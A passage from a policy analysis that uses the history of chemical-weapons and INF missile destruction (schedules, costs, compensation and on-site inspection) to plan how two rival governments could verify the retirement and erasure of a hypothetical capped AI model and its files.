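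Soviet crews did more than half the work in the first year. They destroyed the last SS-12 four months before the 18-month deadline and the last SS-23 a month before it. They slowed to about 17 missiles a month in the final year and destroyed the last launchers on 28 May 1991, four days before the overall deadline.

The INF Treaty's deadlines were met partly because nobody had to build anything complicated. Crews could blow up, burn or saw apart missiles at existing military sites, and by the end of August 1988, three months after the treaty took effect, Soviet crews were working at seven of their eight sites. CWC members had two years just to finish testing a first destruction plant. Soviet crews could also bring missiles to a few central places, while American law prevented the Army from doing the same with chemical shells. The INF Treaty also didn't require either side to destroy its nuclear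 warheads, the hardest component to deal with, so each side kept its own.

Each government also watched the other do the same work. If Soviet crews had stopped, the Americans would have known within weeks and could have stopped too. This probably kept both sides to the schedule, but it can't be the whole explanation, because in 1990 the same two governments agreed to start destroying most of their chemical weapons under each other's inspection, and that agreement never took effect. An earlier exchange of data on those weapons had also gone badly because American officials doubted the Soviet figures. For the missiles, by contrast, the governments had agreed on the lists and the methods of destruction before the schedule began.

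### Would retiring a model run late too?

Governments took 26 years to destroy their chemical weapons, but most of the causes of delay do not apply to AI models, because erasing a model requires no destruction plant and no permits. The delay is therefore weak evidence that rollback would take as long.

Domestic politics could still delay destruction. Residents near Lexington objected only to how the weapons would be destroyed, yet Congress's response to them helped delay the work for over a decade. M's owner and its customers would object to the destruction itself. Governments owned the missiles and chemical shells, but a company owns M and could sue for compensation or ask a judge to stop the deletion. A court hearing a copyright case might also order the company to preserve M as evidence.

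Anthropic switched off Fable 5 within about a day of a government order, but that order did not cover the weights. A company facing permanent deletion has much more reason to go to court. Each government should therefore pass the necessary law, including rules on compensation and on evidence for pending lawsuits, before the deletion period begins. Otherwise, a dispute that lawyers could have settled in advance would use up the time set aside for deletion.

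Reciprocity matters more for models than it did for chemical weapons. By the early 1980s the Defense Department considered 90 per cent of the American chemical stockpile obsolete, and Congress ordered its destruction in 1985, twelve years before the CWC took effect. Washington wanted to get rid of the weapons whatever Moscow did, so delays in one country did not stop the destruction plants in the other. The governments holding M and its rival would not erase them unconditionally. Each would wait for proof that the other was ready, and a single unexplained file could stop both erasures.

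Delay in a rollback would therefore look different from delay under the CWC, where destruction moved slowly and fell further behind schedule each year. With models, the two governments might argue for months and destroy nothing, and then both could finish within a day or two.

Missing a deadline would also be more dangerous with M than with chemical weapons, which leak and corrode in storage, because M would work as well on the last day as on the first. The treaty should set one deadline for ending use of a model and another for erasing its files. A government could reasonably get a few extra weeks to erase an encrypted copy in a sealed room. It should get almost no extra time to let customers or its own staff keep using the model, except for the few users, such as hospitals, that need longer to switch.

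### Why percentage steps don't work for a single file

The CWC's percentage steps were meant to keep rivals roughly in balance while both disarmed, which the treaty text calls "levelling out". Russia started with about 40,000 tonnes and the United States with about 28,000. If both had destroyed exactly 45 per cent by year seven, they would have held 22,000 and 15,400 tonnes, and the gap would have shrunk from 12,000 tonnes to 6,600 without either side being suddenly exposed at any stage.

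The balance did not last. In April 2012 Russia still had about 15,000 tonnes of chemical weapons and the United States less than 3,000, but neither government stopped destroying its stockpile because of the gap. The steps were still useful early on, when governments trusted each other less.

Suppose the company deletes 247 of the 248 files on Model M's register and keeps one copy of the finished weights. It has met a target of 99 per cent but can still run M as well as before. Each shell a state destroys leaves it with one fewer to fire, whereas deleting a spare copy of the weights is only a slight inconvenience to the company.

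Percentages could still apply to M's use, because each data centre that stops running the model reduces the number of people it can serve. The six-month withdrawal calendar already reduces use in stages by closing data centres in pairs.

Stages could also work if each side had several models above the line. On each agreed date, both sides would retire their most capable remaining model. If one side had two such models and its rival had five, the rival would still have its three weakest after the first side had retired both of its own. Negotiators could set the last dates close together to shorten that period.

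The last copy of a model is harder to deal with, because whichever side deletes last briefly has the only one left. If one side erases its model at noon and the other has until midnight, the second side has twelve hours to change its mind.

Because a model fits on a portable drive, the two governments could have each company put one encrypted copy on a drive and have couriers take both drives to a neutral city. Unlike sending the file over a network, carrying a drive creates no new copy along the way. The days below continue the withdrawal calendar.

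| Day | What happens on both sides |
|---|---|
| 240 | Inspectors finish checking the closed data centres |
| 242 | Both drives arrive in the neutral city, where guards from both governments watch them |
| 245 | Crews start overwriting every other file on the two registers |
| 255 | Inspectors confirm that those files are gone |
| 270 | Officials put both drives into the same shredder, one after the other |

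If either side refused to overwrite its other files, the rival could take its own drive home and restart its model. Neither side would gain by stalling, because both would keep an intact model until the last few minutes. Bringing both countries' last missiles to one place would have been impractical, and doing the same with the last nerve gas shells would have been reckless.

The negotiators would also have to decide who can halt the countdown. If either government can do so alone, one that regrets the deal could invent a suspicion on day 269. If both have to agree, a government that finds real evidence of cheating on day 269 would lose its model unless the other consented to a delay. Allowing each side one 30-day halt, provided it shows the other its evidence, seems a fair compromise. After that, the shredding would go ahead unless both governments agreed to postpone it. This reverses the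 default under the CWC, where a state that missed its deadline kept its weapons.

The exchange is fair only if each drive holds the last copy of its model, and nobody present at the shredding could confirm that.

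## Paying for destruction

The two drives shredded in the neutral city would cost about $2,000 to replace. The United States has spent about $40 billion destroying its chemical weapons. It spent between $775 million and $1.55 billion carrying out the INF Treaty, and less than a tenth of that went to destroying missiles. Most of the cost of retiring Model M would be its owner's lost income.

### How $1.7 billion became $40 billion

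In 1985 the Army expected to spend about $1.7 billion building and running a destruction plant at every site that stored munitions filled with finished agent, according to the General Accounting Office's *Chemical Munitions* (1985). By May 1990 the estimate had doubled, according to the same office's *Chemical Weapons* (1990). The biggest single jump came later, when the estimate rose by 80 per cent, from $13.2 billion to $23.7 billion (Congressional Research Service, 2002).

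| Year reported | Estimated cost of the programme | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | $1.7 billion | GAO |
| 1990 | Over $3.4 billion | GAO |
| 1991 | $6.5 billion | GAO |
| 1995 | $11.9 billion | GAO |
| 1997 | $12.4 billion | GAO |
| 2000 | $14.9 billion | GAO |
| 2002 | $23.7 billion | Congressional Research Service |

Both published totals for the whole programme are unofficial. The Arms Control Association added up congressional appropriations from 1986 to the end of the 2022 budget year and got $41.7 billion in 2021 prices. In Axios' *U.S. destroys last of massive chemical weapons stockpile* (2023), John Isaacs of the Council for a Livable World, which campaigns against weapons of mass destruction, put the total at around $40 billion. Consumer prices rose about two and a half times between 1985 and 2021. The programme's first cost estimate would therefore be about $4.3 billion in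 2021 prices, so the cost grew roughly tenfold in real terms.

The 1985 estimate already assumed a plant at every site, so the ban on moving munitions between states does not explain that growth. The ban did rule out the cheaper plan the Army considered next, shipping everything to three large incinerators.

The Congressional Research Service listed six causes for the cost increase it reported in 2002. The first plant, on Johnston Atoll, had destroyed weapons more slowly than planners expected. The schedule had lengthened, environmental rules had changed and the stockpile was in worse condition than the Army had thought. Equipment, labour and construction cost more, and so did preparing nearby towns for an accident.

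Several of these causes raised costs through delays. A destruction plant needs its trained crew, alarms and guards even on days when it destroys nothing. For the 2004 budget year the Defense Department asked for $1.65 billion, of which $1.19 billion was for operations and maintenance and only $119 million for construction, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Chemical Weapons Convention*. When most of the budget goes to operations and maintenance, a programme that runs years late becomes much more expensive, even if construction stays within its estimate.

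The last tenth of the stockpile, at Pueblo and Blue Grass (the depot near Lexington), cost about a third of the total. The Department of Defense Inspector General's *Chemical Demilitarization–Assembled Chemical Weapons Alternatives Program* (2018) gave an estimate of $12.1 billion for the two sites as of June 2017. By December 2022 the estimate was $14.3 billion, according to the Department of Defense's *Selected Acquisition Report* (2022). American law requires the Pentagon to tell Congress when a programme's cost per unit rises far above its baseline, and to certify the programme as essential if the rise is "critical". This programme, whose unit was a ton of agent, reported critical rises in 2006 and 2010 and a smaller one in 2017.

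Destroying the chemical weapons at Pueblo cost $6.9 billion and those at Blue Grass $7.4 billion, although Pueblo had five times as much agent. A plant built for a small stock still needs its own design, permits, trial runs and demolition.

The government is still spending money to clean and close the two plants. In July 2023 officials expected this to cost another $2 billion to $3 billion, according to the Department of Defense's *Senior Officials Host Media Roundtable* (2023). Closure should end in the 2028 budget year, according to the *Program Executive Office, Assembled Chemical Weapons Alternatives Overview* (2026) from PEO ACWA, which runs the closure.

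None of these totals covers the full cost of dealing with old chemical weapons buried on American soil, which are much more expensive to deal with than stored weapons because they must first be found. In December 1994, GAO's *Chemical Weapons Disposal* reported an Army estimate that finding and destroying them would take 40 years and $16.6 billion, and warned that the figure would probably rise. That was already more than the estimate for the whole declared stockpile at the time.

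### What Russia spent, and who helped

When Russia joined the CWC in 1997, its destruction programme was estimated to cost roughly $7 billion, which the government could not afford without large-scale foreign help, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia's New Plan For Chemical Weapons Destruction*. Three years of inaction followed. Interfax's *Russia earmarks $678 million for chemical disarmament in 2006* (2006) reported that spending then rose from 500 million roubles (about $19 million) in 2000 to 18.3 billion ($678 million) in 2006.

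*Russia spends over 330 bln rubles to scrap chemical weapons* (Interfax, 2017) reports that the head of Russia's chemical disarmament commission told Vladimir Putin the country had spent over 330 billion roubles by March 2017, six months before its last plant finished. That was about $5.6 billion at the March 2017 exchange rate, but Russia spent much of the money when a rouble was worth about twice as much, which would put the total nearer $11 billion.

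Foreign governments promised a large share of the money. Interfax's *Foreign aid for disposal of Russian chemical weapons could reach 50%* reports that Sergei Kiriyenko, an earlier head of the commission, said the plan called for one third to come from abroad and that the share could reach half. The United States paid about $1 billion for most of the plant at Shchuch'ye, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit. SIPRI's *The forgotten science of cooperative threat reduction* records that Germany worked on plant design and supplied an incinerator and a system for draining munitions, and that the European Union paid for filters. A Government of Canada list of other donors includes Belgium, the Czech Republic, Finland, France, Ireland and Italy.

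Foreign aid came late. Interfax's *$217Mln in aid invested in Russian chemical disarmament* reported that foreign governments had put in $217 million and that Russia hoped for over $1 billion more within five years. A Russian foreign ministry official later complained of "a significant gap" between what donors declared and what they provided, according to the Arms Control Association. If donors gave $1 billion to $2 billion in all, they covered about a tenth to a quarter of the cost, well short of the half Kiriyenko had mentioned.

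### The possessor pays, with exceptions

Article IV of the CWC makes each state pay for destroying its own chemical weapons. The state must also pay for the OPCW to verify their storage and destruction, unless the Executive Council decides otherwise. Most members had never made chemical weapons, and the rule spared them from paying for the members that had. A similar rule makes Japan pay to destroy the chemical weapons its army left in China.

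The Convention allows other states to help, and they did when possessors were poor or at war. Albania had little money, so the United States paid for most of the work through Cooperative Threat Reduction, the programme it had created to help the former Soviet republics secure and destroy their weapons. The United States also helped Libya.

Syria was the largest exception. Bashar al-Assad said in September 2013 that destroying his arsenal would cost about $1 billion and suggested that the United States should pay. That is about $770,000 for each of the 1,300 tonnes Syria declared. His government did not pay for the destruction abroad. The United States provided the ship *Cape Ray* and its crew, and other governments gave roughly €50 million to an OPCW trust fund that paid commercial plants for much of the rest. Russia was ready to give about $2 million, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia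 Could Put Up $2M for Destruction of Syrian Chemical Weapons* (2013).

The donors had their own reasons to pay, since waiting for Syria or Russia to find the money would have been more dangerous. Sarin in a war zone threatened Syria's neighbours as well as Syrians, and terrorists anywhere could have obtained weapons from an underfunded Russian depot.

### What the INF Treaty cost

The most detailed cost estimate for the missiles comes from the Congressional Budget Office's *U.S. Costs of Verification and Compliance Under Pending Arms Treaties* (1990), which uses the INF Treaty as a worked example for later agreements. Its figures cover only American costs, in millions of 1990 dollars.

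| Item | One-off cost | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Destroying American missiles and equipment | 55–135 | – |
| Watching the Soviet Union destroy its own | 15–30 | – |
| Baseline and close-out inspections, both countries | 25–80 | – |
| Permanent inspection posts at one factory in each country | 150–160 | 30–50 |
| Short-notice inspections, both countries | – | 2–12 |
| Planning, management and research | 55–115 | 5–15 |
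| Total (yearly figures rounded) | 300–520 | 35–75 |

The two inspection posts were the largest expense, and the one in the United States cost more. Soviet inspectors lived beside the Hercules missile plant at Magna, Utah, and the US government reportedly spent about $100 million securing communications in the area to keep them from gathering unrelated secrets. That is comparable to the cost of destroying the American missiles. The X-ray machine that American inspectors used at the Soviet factory cost about $40 million, including its development. The Soviet Union bought no such machine and flew many of its inspectors on Aeroflot, its commercial airline.

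Under the INF Treaty, each side paid its own inspectors and their international flights, and the host paid for escorts, meals, lodging and travel inside the country. So neither government billed the other for inspections the way the OPCW bills a possessor state, and each had a reason to keep the visits it hosted efficient.

The office left out spy satellites, which did much of the monitoring, because their costs were secret. Unofficial sources suggested that one advanced imaging satellite cost about $1.5 billion. The other figures are also uncertain because agencies did not always record treaty spending separately, according to GAO's *Arms Control* (1991), and the recorded sums left out the salaries of full-time military staff.

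Savings on the missiles themselves offset at least some of these costs. GAO reported in March 1988 that the Army expected to avoid spending about $1.2 billion on the Pershing II alone by 1995. The Air Force found over $550 million worth of cruise missile equipment to reuse, including 76 launch control centres at about $6 million each. The treaty may well have saved the United States money overall.

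### Cost per tonne and per missile

Dividing each total by the quantity destroyed gives rough unit costs.

| Programme | Cost | Quantity | Cost per tonne or missile | Main omissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US chemical stockpile | $41.7 billion (2021 prices) | About 28,000 tonnes | $1.5 million | Closure costs after 2022, most buried weapons |
| Pueblo only | $6.9 billion | 2,371 tonnes | $2.9 million | Storage before destruction |
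| Blue Grass only | $7.4 billion | 475 tonnes | $15.6 million | Storage before destruction |
| Russian chemical stockpile | Over 330 billion roubles | About 40,000 tonnes | 8.25 million roubles, or $140,000–275,000 | Probably most foreign aid, and later waste treatment |
| US INF missiles, destruction only | $55–135 million (1990 prices) | 846 missiles | $65,000–160,000 | Inspections, warheads, the price of the missiles |
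| US INF missiles, all treaty costs | $775 million–1.55 billion (1990 prices) | 846 missiles | $0.9–1.8 million | Satellites, Soviet costs |

The Russian figure is much lower partly because wages were lower and partly because Russia postponed some of the waste treatment, so it doesn't show that Russia's plants were five or ten times as efficient. The last row includes the cost of inspecting Soviet missiles in the figure for American ones. Divided among all 2,692 missiles, that cost would be between $290,000 and $580,000 each.

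The $1.5 million per tonne is not a cost of joining the CWC either. The Congressional Budget Office attributed none of the cost of destroying American chemical weapons to arms control, because Congress had ordered their destruction before the talks had made much progress.

The missile figures also leave out the cost of acquiring the weapons. GAO found that the United States had approved $6.05 billion by 1987 for the Pershing II and the ground-launched cruise missile, including development. That is about $8.9 million for each of the 677 missiles of these types that it destroyed, at least 55 times the cost of destroying one. Nobody counted that money as a cost of the treaty, since the government had already spent it. The cost of training Model M raises the same question of whether to count money already spent.

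### An estimate for Model M

All company figures below are assumptions, in 2026 dollars. Privately held developers usually publish no audited accounts, so in a real negotiation the government would probably start from the company's own unaudited figures. A company hoping for compensation would have reason to set them high.

**Training.** Training M took 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 10,000 chips running for 58 days (about 13.9 million chip-hours). At an assumed $3 per chip-hour, the final run cost about $42 million. Experiments, failed runs and salaries usually cost more than the final run. If the whole project cost five times as much as the final run, the total was about $210 million.

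**Lost profit.** Suppose M brings in $5 billion a year in revenue, and half of that pays for the chips and staff that serve the model. The company can move those chips and staff to a weaker, legal model. If customers who account for 60 per cent of revenue switch to it, the company loses $2 billion a year in revenue and $1 billion in profit.

The loss would be temporary. M used 50 times the compute that the cap allows. If the compute needed for a given ability keeps falling threefold a year, as Scher and colleagues estimate, developers could legally match M after about three and a half years. If the loss shrinks steadily to zero over that time, it adds up to about $1.8 billion. A treaty that also restricted research into better training methods would prolong M's lead and increase the loss.

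Suppose 20,000 business customers each need 80 hours of staff time, at $100 an hour, to switch to another model. That would cost them $160 million in total. Replacing the six fine-tuned versions and 30 adapters at $100,000 each would add $3.6 million.

The Congressional Budget Office put the cost of a short-notice INF inspection at up to about $115,000, or roughly $290,000 in today's prices. At that price, ten baseline visits, ten visits to closed data centres and five to backup sites would cost about $7 million. No agreed tools yet exist for checking weights without exposing them. If developing them cost as much as research did under the INF Treaty, that would add between $125 million and $250 million.

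| Item | Cost | Who bears it first |
|---|---|---|
| Erasing files, drives and couriers | Under $1 million | Company |
| Lost profit | $1.8 billion | Company |
| Customers' switching costs | $164 million | Customers |
| Inspection visits | $7 million | Governments |
| Developing inspection tools | $125–250 million | Governments |
| Total | $2.1–2.2 billion | |
| Training bill, not added | $210 million | Company, already spent |

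The total leaves out the cost of training M because the company spent that money to earn M's profits, and adding it to the lost profits would count the same loss twice. A court might still base compensation on the training cost, since it is easier to document than lost profits.

Lost profit makes up more than four fifths of the total and depends heavily on how many customers stay. If customers providing 10 per cent of revenue left, instead of 40 per cent, lost profit would fall to about $450 million. That might happen, because the rival's model would also be destroyed and customers would not have a much better model to switch to. At the original 40 per cent, if M earned $25 billion a year instead of $5 billion, lost profit would be $9 billion. The estimate leaves out the value of the work customers could have done with a better model, and M's value to the state's armed forces and intelligence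 services.

### Who would pay for it

Governments owned the chemical weapons and the missiles, so "the possessor pays" meant that taxpayers paid. For M, the same rule could mean that either the company or its government pays. In the United States, the question would probably go to court. The Constitution requires the government to pay "just compensation" when it takes private property for public use. But in 1928 the Supreme Court let Virginia order owners to cut down diseased cedar trees that threatened nearby apple orchards, without compensating them for the trees' lost value. The company would argue that the state had taken a valuable asset, and the government would argue that M, like the cedars, threatened others.

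In 1991, GAO concluded from the INF Treaty that private contractors affected by a treaty should have the chance to respond to proposals about their property. The INF contractors had already sold their missiles to the government, but M's owner would be losing future income and so would have far more reason to lobby against ratification.

Paying the full $1.8 billion would remove much of that opposition, but once talks on a cap became public, developers could rush to train large models in the hope that governments would buy them out. Governments could limit this by compensating only for models finished before the talks began, and only up to the audited cost of development. M's owner would then receive about $210 million and bear most of the loss itself. That is harsh, but when a government bans a product as dangerous, the owner often gets nothing.

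The chemical record suggests that cost alone would not stop states from signing a treaty with such a rule. Russia joined the CWC although it could not pay to destroy its stockpile, and destruction was delayed. This is weaker evidence for AI than it looks, though, because destroying chemical weapons saved the cost of guarding them and gave up no income, whereas destroying M would end the income it earns.

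Even so, $2.2 billion is a small sum for a government that could train M's equivalent. It is about a twentieth of what the United States spent destroying its chemical weapons. A state that refused would more likely be protecting the model's military or commercial advantage, and compensation could not make up for losing that advantage while the state doubted that its rival had given up the same thing. Money would matter more to a state with a single struggling developer. Other governments could pay part of the compensation, as they helped pay for destruction at Shchuch'ye, or give the developer's customers access to a permitted model.

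## Witnessing the destruction of declared stocks

Before letting the company erase Model M, the government that holds it would want more than a promise that the rival's model would be erased too. Under both the Chemical Weapons Convention and the INF Treaty, foreign inspectors went to the place of destruction, checked the weapons against the owner's list, watched them being destroyed and signed a report.

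### Following a shell through a chemical plant

Observers can watch a missile explode from a safe distance, but a chemical plant destroys nerve agent inside pipes and furnaces. OPCW inspectors therefore had to track the agent from the storage bunker to the waste tank, using counts, seals, instruments and samples.

Under the CWC's verification rules, published by the Federation of American Scientists, OPCW staff had to send the state a draft inspection plan at least 270 days before a destruction plant started work. They based it on pipe layouts, expected flow rates and other details the state had to supply. They visited the plant at least 240 days before the start, and the Executive Council was supposed to finish reviewing the plan 60 days after that. Inspectors returned at least 60 days before the start to install and test their instruments.

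At the storage depot, inspectors counted the munitions and used seals that would show if anyone removed any during the count. They could also choose individual shells and fix a tamper-evident tag to each. Every tagged shell had to be sampled before destruction ended, so the owner could not swap it for another. The state had to give inspectors written notice of each shipment's contents at least four hours before it left for the plant. In April 2021, inspectors at the Blue Grass depot accounted for every weapon still in storage and checked the paperwork for all munitions sent to the plant since October 2020, according to the Garrard Central Record's *Chemical Weapons Convention Inspection A Success*.

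The template for the next stage is the OPCW's *Model Facility Agreement for Chemical Weapons Destruction Facilities* (2000). Inspectors may seal the containers in which shells arrive, and the seals stay on until workers open the containers and the inspectors can count the contents. Inspectors then:

- count the munitions going into the destruction area
- follow the temperature, pressure and chemical concentrations at each stage
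- have samples taken at agreed points and check how much agent remains in the end product
- confirm that workers have mutilated the metal bodies
- search vehicles leaving the plant, where the agreement provides for it.

Inspectors, working in shifts, may stay at the plant for as long as it is destroying weapons, but they may not operate any equipment. If they want a valve opened, they ask the state's representative. They take photographs with an instant camera, two identical pictures in a row.

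The records from each stage of destruction should agree. Suppose 1,000 shells arrive, each holding 5 kilograms of mustard. The plant should end up with 1,000 empty bodies, and about 5 tonnes of agent should have passed through the flow meter. If the meter shows 4.6 tonnes, the inspectors have to account for 400 kilograms. Some mustard may have solidified and stuck to the inside of the shells, in which case the empty bodies will weigh too much. If the bodies weigh the right amount, the shortfall is more serious because residue doesn't explain it. Within 24 hours of the end of an inspection, the team leader gives the host a signed document with the preliminary findings. The host's representative countersigns it to confirm that he has read the findings, which doesn't mean that he agrees with them. After each period of destruction, the OPCW confirms the quantity that the state says it has destroyed.

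Small jobs are inspected in the same way, with fewer people. The OPCW's *Agreed Detailed Plan for the Verification of the Destruction of Chemical Weapons* (2024) covers three drums of mustard and chloropicrin, a choking agent, that Germany had declared as abandoned weapons and planned to burn at Munster. It provides for no more than five inspectors, for up to five days at a time and probably no more than two visits. They could use the plant's own cameras, flow-meter records and weight tickets, and have samples taken from the slag and brine. The plan gives the total as 313.7 kilograms, but the weights it lists for the three drums add up to 286.7. The difference is probably a clerical error, but it is the inspectors' job to check.

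Large plants needed far more inspectors. NACWC's *Destruction*, a page from India's national authority for the CWC, reports that the OPCW carried out 2,053 inspections at 46 destruction facilities, using 236,150 inspector-days, or a little over three for each tonne destroyed. In 2009, chemical weapons inspections took 15,174 inspection days, 83 per cent of the OPCW's total (OPCW 2010), equivalent to about 42 inspectors on duty every day of the year. By 2018, after Russia had finished destroying its stockpile, the figure had fallen to 3,739 days (OPCW 2019), or about ten inspectors a day.

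The inspectors' last job was to confirm that no chemical munitions remained in storage at Blue Grass. The Garrard Central Record's *Chemical Weapons Convention inspection a success* reported that an OPCW team did so on 9 August 2023, a month after the plant destroyed the last American chemical rocket.

### The last SS-20s

An INF elimination inspection was simpler. The owner gave 30 days' notice of the site and the expected start and finish dates. The other side gave notice 72 hours before its inspectors arrived. Crews could not destroy anything until the inspectors were there, and the inspectors stayed until the work was finished.

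Inspectors first checked that the missile in front of them was the one on the list. At the first American elimination, in Texas on 8 September 1988, 12 Soviet inspectors examined two Pershing IA stages and then watched technicians bolt them to test stands and fire the motors. The firing was also a check that the stages were real, because a dummy stage would not have burned. A photograph in Harahan shows a Soviet inspector reading the scales before the elimination of a Pershing II.

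Sometimes the items did not match the paperwork. At Davis-Monthan Air Force Base in Arizona, Soviet inspectors noticed cruise missile canisters 20 inches shorter than those in the treaty's reference photographs. They also spent about an hour asking why some training missiles differed from others. Lieutenant Colonel Stephen Boyd, an American escort, inferred that they suspected the United States had more models of the missile than it had declared. The Americans explained that the training missiles served different purposes, and the Soviet team noted the variation in its report without calling it a treaty problem.

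The Soviet Union destroyed its last SS-20s in May 1991 at Kapustin Yar, a missile test range in southern Russia. The United States sent 20 inspectors led by Captain John Williams of the Navy, compared with nine for the last SS-12. At about four in the afternoon, the Soviet crew blew up the final two missiles, bringing the number of SS-20s destroyed to 654, as many as the Soviet Union had declared. Williams and a Soviet colonel both signed the inspection report. Harahan dates the event to 12 May, but a photograph caption in the same book gives 13 May, and the State Department gives 11 May.

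The On-Site Inspection Agency counted 452 American inspections from 1 July 1988 to about June 1994, when it wrote its status report. The count includes baseline, elimination, short-notice and close-out inspections, but not the permanent monitoring of the factory at Votkinsk. The report's table adds up to 459 for the same four kinds, presumably because someone updated the table but not the text. Of those 459 inspections, 137 were elimination inspections, so inspectors witnessed destruction on fewer than a third of the visits. Each elimination team saw about 13 missiles destroyed, on average.

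### Rivals or an international body

Williams worked for the rival government, while the inspectors at Blue Grass worked for an international organisation. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, Alva Myrdal Centre, Uppsala University, June 2026) examines who does the inspecting under 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. In two-party treaties, the parties inspected each other 95 per cent of the time, and an international body did the inspecting 4.9 per cent of the time. In treaties with more members, an international body did the inspecting 47.4 per cent of the time.

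Their explanation is that two governments can organise visits to each other, but mutual inspection becomes unmanageable with a hundred or more members, and an accused state finds it harder to dismiss a neutral body's findings as political. The percentages are shares of mechanisms, not treaties, so an agreement with many kinds of inspection counts for more than one with few. By this measure, most mechanisms in the larger treaties did not use a neutral inspectorate.

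*Trust but Quantify*, another analysis from the centre, suggests that rivals secure stricter inspections. Wan, Miars and colleagues scored 31 agreements from 0 to 100 on matters such as how far inspectors could go and whether their visits were automatic. The INF Treaty scored 53.74, behind only the two START treaties on American and Soviet or Russian long-range nuclear weapons. The researchers chose the weights, so the ranking is more meaningful than the exact scores. They attribute the high scores to political symmetry, since both superpowers had the incentive and the ability to demand thorough inspection of each other.

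M and its rival fit that pattern, because each government would have a strong motive to notice a missing file. But a Soviet inspector who measured a Pershing II learned its dimensions, whereas an inspector with access to M's weights could copy the whole model. An international body would reduce that danger without removing it, and it would have trouble hiring. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of international arms inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, compared with $500,000 to $3 million for senior engineers at leading AI companies.

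A mixed team may be best for M. Inspectors from both governments would watch everything, and technicians from a neutral body would run the equipment that handles the files. This would also be easier to extend if more states joined the cap.

### Watching Model M disappear

The inspectors would start with M's register, which lists 248 files and their hashes. A file whose hash matches is almost certainly the registered one, and the baseline test would already have shown that the registered file was M.

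The inspectors need a computer that both sides trust to calculate the hashes, because the company knows all 248 in advance and a dishonest computer could print the right one without reading the file. They could buy two identical machines from ordinary stock, choose one at random for the job and let experts from both governments take the other apart. The chosen machine would have no network connection, and both sides would watch its memory and storage being shredded at the end of the visit, so that no copy of M left the room. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues propose something similar on a much larger scale, a data centre that rival states have jointly verified and that can run checks without exposing either side's secrets. They judge that rules on computation in data centres, which are harder to verify than M's files, cannot be verified today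 but could be after five years of serious effort.

With the file identified, the inspectors can watch one of two things:

The inspectors' computer overwrites the drive with random numbers and reads them all back. Random data cannot be compressed, so if a 20-terabyte drive returns 20 terabytes correctly, it has no ordinary space left for M. Hashing a 1-terabyte copy, overwriting it and reading back the random numbers would each take a little over an hour. The three passes would take almost three days for the eleven full drives that could hold the whole register, if the inspectors worked on all the drives at once.

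Solid-state drives need to be shredded, because overwriting can miss their spare cells. On a 20-terabyte drive with 7 per cent spare, those cells could hold another 1.4 terabytes, which is enough for a complete copy of M. The inspectors compute the hash first and keep the drive in sight until it reaches the shredder, so that the company can't substitute a blank one.

The destruction of copies in the memory of working chips is easier to confirm, because inspectors can watch staff cut the power. Copies that a storage system has spread across shared drives are harder, because only the company's own software records where each block of M is stored. Inspectors would see the command to delete the blocks but have to trust the company's system to carry it out. This is a good reason to require owners to keep registered models on separate drives from the day the treaty takes effect.

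The two drives bound for the neutral city need an extra step because their contents are encrypted and their hashes won't match the register. The inspectors would compute the hash of the unencrypted file on the trusted computer, encrypt the file there and record the hash of the result. Officials could then check the drives against that second hash before shredding them on day 270.

For each file, the signed report would list the hash, the drive's serial number, and the method and time of destruction. The inspectors would then remove the file from the register, as Americans did with SS-20 missiles.

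### What American regulators accept as proof

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has ordered companies to delete models. In 2021 it gave Everalbum, the maker of a photo storage app, 90 days to delete the face recognition models it had developed with customers' pictures. In 2022 a court order in an FTC case required WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, to destroy models built on data it had collected from children without their parents' permission. In both cases the proof of deletion was a written statement sworn under penalty of perjury.

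The 2023 order against Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain that had used face recognition to spot suspected shoplifters, went further. It required the company to delete the images and any models derived from them, tell outside firms that had received them to do the same, and ask those firms for written confirmation. In January 2025 the FTC finalized an order requiring Gravy Analytics, which sold people's location data, to delete old data and the products built from it, again with written confirmation. Private settlements can leave the models in place. When Anthropic settled with a group of authors in 2025, it agreed to destroy the pirated book files it had downloaded but kept the models it had trained.

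None of these orders required a hash or an inspector to watch the deletion. The FTC can demand records and interview staff afterwards, and a company that breaks an order risks fines of over $50,000 per violation. An executive who lies in the sworn statement can go to prison. This is probably enough to deter a photo app company, because its model isn't worth the legal risk of keeping it.

M is worth far more, and no court could punish a foreign government for a false statement, so the rival would treat a sworn declaration from M's owner as another claim by the other side. Still, the orders require something that a witness cannot supply, because the executive swears that the company has deleted everything the order covers, including files that no inspector has seen.

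### What the signed reports leave open

Inspectors distinguish between a *correct* declaration, in which everything listed is true, and a *complete* one, which leaves nothing out. Witnessing destruction provides excellent evidence that a declaration is correct. When crews blew up 654 SS-20s in front of American inspectors, they proved that the Soviet Union had owned at least 654 and no longer had those. The inspectors' reports would have been the same if it had hidden a 655th, so they could not show that the declaration was complete.

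This is why the OPCW announced in July 2023 that it had verified the destruction of all *declared* stockpiles. Four months later, the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Conference of the States Parties* (2023) noted that achievement and also reported on Syria. Syria's 1,300 declared tonnes had been destroyed, but the Director-General said that its declaration "still cannot be considered accurate and complete". Of the 24 questions his staff had raised since 2014, 20 remained open. The people who witnessed the destruction had done their job, which was to confirm the destruction of what Syria had listed.

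Harack and colleagues include the "asymmetric burden of proof for verifying negative claims" among the main challenges of checking AI agreements. A file's owner can prove that it has the file by producing it, but nothing it could produce would prove that it has no others. Inspectors could match the hashes of all 248 files on M's register, watch every drive being erased and sign every page, and their report would be the same if the company had left a 249th file off the register.

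## Searching for stocks that were not declared

Undeclared weapons turned up under both treaties, even though inspectors had checked all the declared ones. Most were found after a change of government, and one was found because somebody used it.

### What Syria left out

Syria's last declared chemicals left the country in June 2014, but OPCW staff doubted that it had declared everything. Samples from a military research site contained traces of chemicals linked to the nerve agents sarin and VX, which Syria had not reported having there. In 2014 Assad's government admitted to having a plant for making ricin, a poison from castor beans, and by 2021 it had amended its declaration 17 times.

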